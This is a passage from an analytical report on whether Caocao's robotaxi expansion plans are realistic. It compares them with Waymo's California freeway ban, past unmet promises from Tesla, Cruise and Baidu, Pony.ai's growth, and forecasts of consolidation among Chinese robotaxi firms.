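The company most like Caocao is Ruqi, a ride-hailing platform backed by the Guangzhou carmaker GAC. In October 2025 it announced plans to build a fleet of over 10,000 robotaxis with partners within five years. Ruqi has mixed robotaxis with human-driven cars in Guangzhou since 2022. It started more than two years before Caocao, yet its target is a tenth the size of Caocao's. Caocao's ride-hailing business is several times larger, which justifies some of the difference but hardly all of it.

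### California's ban on Waymo's freeway driving

Popa (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state on 11 November 2026. Six days earlier, three of the cars had driven into a construction closure on Highway 101. The day after that incident, another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

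Waymo said that its cars hit nothing on Highway 101 and that nobody was hurt. The DMV acted because the problem kept recurring. Waymo had already stopped its freeway rides in May after similar incidents. It then issued a software recall covering 3,871 vehicles and resumed the rides in late July. After the November order, it paused freeway rides in all its other markets.

Waymo has more experience with driverless service than any other company in the table, and it had already tried once to fix this fault. Caocao should therefore expect restrictions too, even if its cars drive well. A ban on fast roads would hurt Caocao more than most companies, because it wants to focus on trips to airports and stations, and many of those routes use expressways.

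But the DMV restricted one company on one type of road. Waymo still gives more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets, or about 18 a day for each car. After the Wuhan stoppage, Bloomberg reported that China had stopped issuing new permits to any robotaxi company, though state media denied a "comprehensive suspension", according to Lee. A pause like that does little damage to a company whose cars are already on the road, but Caocao needs permits for almost its entire 2027 fleet.

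### How did earlier promises turn out?

| Promise | Outcome | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 2018: orders for up to 20,000 Jaguars and 62,000 Chrysler minivans | About 4,000 cars of all models in October 2026 | The software took years longer than expected |
| Tesla, April 2019: over a million robotaxis in 2020 | First paid rides in June 2025, with an employee aboard | The software could not drive unsupervised |
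| General Motors, January 2020: the Cruise Origin, later due for production in 2023 | Cancelled in July 2024 | A serious accident, uncertain approval and high cost |
| Baidu, November 2021: 65 cities by 2025 and 100 by 2030 | 30 cities by October 2026 | Probably slow permits, since each city decides for itself |
| Pony.ai, early 2025: 1,000 robotaxis by the end of the year | About 1,160 | Models ready for production and an existing driverless service |

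A shortage of cars caused none of these failures, so Geely's factories would not have helped Tesla or Waymo. Elon Musk's million robotaxis were mostly going to be cars that Tesla's customers already owned, which a software update was supposed to turn into taxis. Waymo could have taken delivery of far more Jaguars than it did.

The closest precedent for the Eva Cab is the Cruise Origin, an electric people carrier with facing seats and no steering wheel or pedals. General Motors planned to build it for Cruise, its robotaxi subsidiary, which already gave driverless rides in San Francisco. In October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran over her and dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of withholding video of the dragging.

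General Motors paused the Origin, then dropped it for a conventional car, the Chevrolet Bolt. The company said regulators might not approve the Origin's design and the Bolt would be cheaper per vehicle. In December 2024 it stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business, after spending more than $10 billion. Geely could face each of these problems with the Eva Cab, although Chinese regulators may be quicker to approve a car without controls if the central government wants one.

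Pony.ai kept its promise under much easier conditions. It had about 270 robotaxis at the start of 2025 and grew by a factor of about 4.3 in one year, the same factor that Caocao needs to average each year. But Pony.ai had been running driverless services since 2023, and its partners only had to fit its equipment to models they already made. Caocao's promise is also for the following year, but it has a new vehicle and no driverless service.

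Five well-known cases are a small sample, and people remember spectacular failures best. The technology has also improved since 2019, when it was unclear whether anybody could run thousands of driverless cars. Several companies now do. The old failures are therefore weak evidence against the industry's plans for 2030, though they are better evidence against a company that has yet to show that its own software can operate driverless cars.

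Tesla's recent progress is the best argument for Caocao's plan. Passengers in Austin have paid for rides in Cybercabs since 3 September 2026, according to *Tesla Will Sell Cybercabs By The End Of 2026* (Potter, 2026), and Tesla had registered more than 1,100 of the cars within twelve weeks. A fleet of purpose-built cars without steering wheels can evidently grow quickly once the factory, software and permits are ready.

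Tesla took almost 23 months to reach that point after unveiling the Cybercab. At the same pace, the first paid Eva Cab rides would come in March 2028. Tesla had already been running Model Ys without safety monitors since January 2026, so it did not have to prove the software and the new car at the same time. It also deals with one state government in Texas, where cities can't set their own rules for driverless cars.

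### Do Caocao's advantages make up for its late start?

Gong told Reuters that Caocao has "a very big advantage" because it can expand abroad alongside Geely. Having a carmaker as a parent helps with price, repairs and credit, but it does not guarantee long-term support. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint robotaxi company, Argo AI, in 2022, and General Motors gave up on Cruise two years later. Geely also sells robotaxis to WeRide, so it can profit from the industry even if Caocao fails.

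Caocao's riders are a stronger advantage. Lee reports that Pony.ai has more than 1.5 million registered users in China. Caocao has tens of millions, even allowing for double counting. Apollo Go provided about 350,000 driverless rides in its busiest week, and Caocao gets several times that many ride requests in a day.

Caocao's rivals can get riders in other ways, though. WeRide gets passengers through Uber and Grab. Pony.ai increasingly works with ride-hailing platforms and taxi companies that buy and run the cars, while it supplies the driving system and takes a share of the fares. These partners also know how to clean, insure and repair a large fleet, so contracts with them can give Pony.ai much of the same operating experience that Caocao has.

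Caocao can't catch up on driving experience as easily. At 200 kilometres a day per car, its current fleet would need almost two years to cover the distance Apollo Go drove in the third quarter of 2026. Afari's work on Geely's private cars makes up for some of this gap, but those cars have drivers who step in when the software makes a mistake.

Starting late has some benefits, because sensors are cheaper now, regulators have written clearer rules, and Caocao can learn from other companies' accidents. Waymo has led in the United States for years, so WeRide's chairman, Han Xu, was exaggerating when he said, according to Lau, that each leader in this industry stays ahead for only three to five months. Still, Tesla expanded quickly, going from its first rides without a monitor to more than 1,800 registered cars within a year. Caocao could still succeed if the Geely group's software is good enough,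 but the riders and factories won't help much if it isn't.

### Will only three or four companies survive?

Gong is probably right that many robotaxi companies will disappear, because most of them are losing money quickly. 凤凰网 calculates that WeRide's cash and similar holdings fell from about 7.1 billion yuan to 4.7 billion in the first nine months of 2026. WeRide also spent 1.45 times its third-quarter revenue on research. At that rate of decline, its holdings would last about 17 months, but its finance chief says they will last more than four years. At the latest adjusted loss of 337 million yuan a quarter, they would last about three and a half years. That seems a fairer estimate, since some of the fall may come from one-off spending.

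Chinese self-driving companies have struggled before. In 2022, Pony.ai's chief executive, Peng Jun, told his staff that the company's first goal was to "stay alive", according to 虎嗅网's *小马智行2026年Q3营收2.99亿元创新高，Robotaxi收入同比增长165.4%但盈利未转正* (2026). Lau lists several Chinese driving-software companies that have since collapsed or come close, including Zongmu, whose investors included Lenovo and Xiaomi.

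The number "three or four" is much less certain. Pony.ai needs 40,000 to 50,000 cars for positive cash flow. Four companies of that size would have about 180,000 cars and give 3.6 million rides a day, at 20 rides per car. Chinese ride-hailing platforms handle roughly 30 million rides a day, so if robotaxis took a third of them, there would be room for about eleven such companies. City governments may also protect local companies, as they have long done with carmakers.

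Gong's forecasts of 100,000 cars and a 15 per cent share would imply about 670,000 robotaxis in China if all of Caocao's cars were there. At 20 rides a day each, they would carry the equivalent of over 40 per cent of today's ride-hailing trips. The total could be lower in 2030 without contradicting either forecast, because Gong gave no date for the 15 per cent share and some of Caocao's cars will be abroad.

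If only three or four companies survive, Pony.ai, WeRide and Baidu are the obvious candidates. Caocao is well connected, but it would have to overtake one of them or compete with Didi, Xpeng and others for a fourth place, which makes it an outsider among robotaxi companies.

But the forecast mixes two kinds of business. Software developers have to pay for years of research, and few may survive. Companies that own cars and find passengers can buy the driving system from others, so there could be dozens of them. Caocao is in the second group. If Afari falls behind, Caocao could buy software from a surviving developer, as it already plans to do in Europe with May Mobility.
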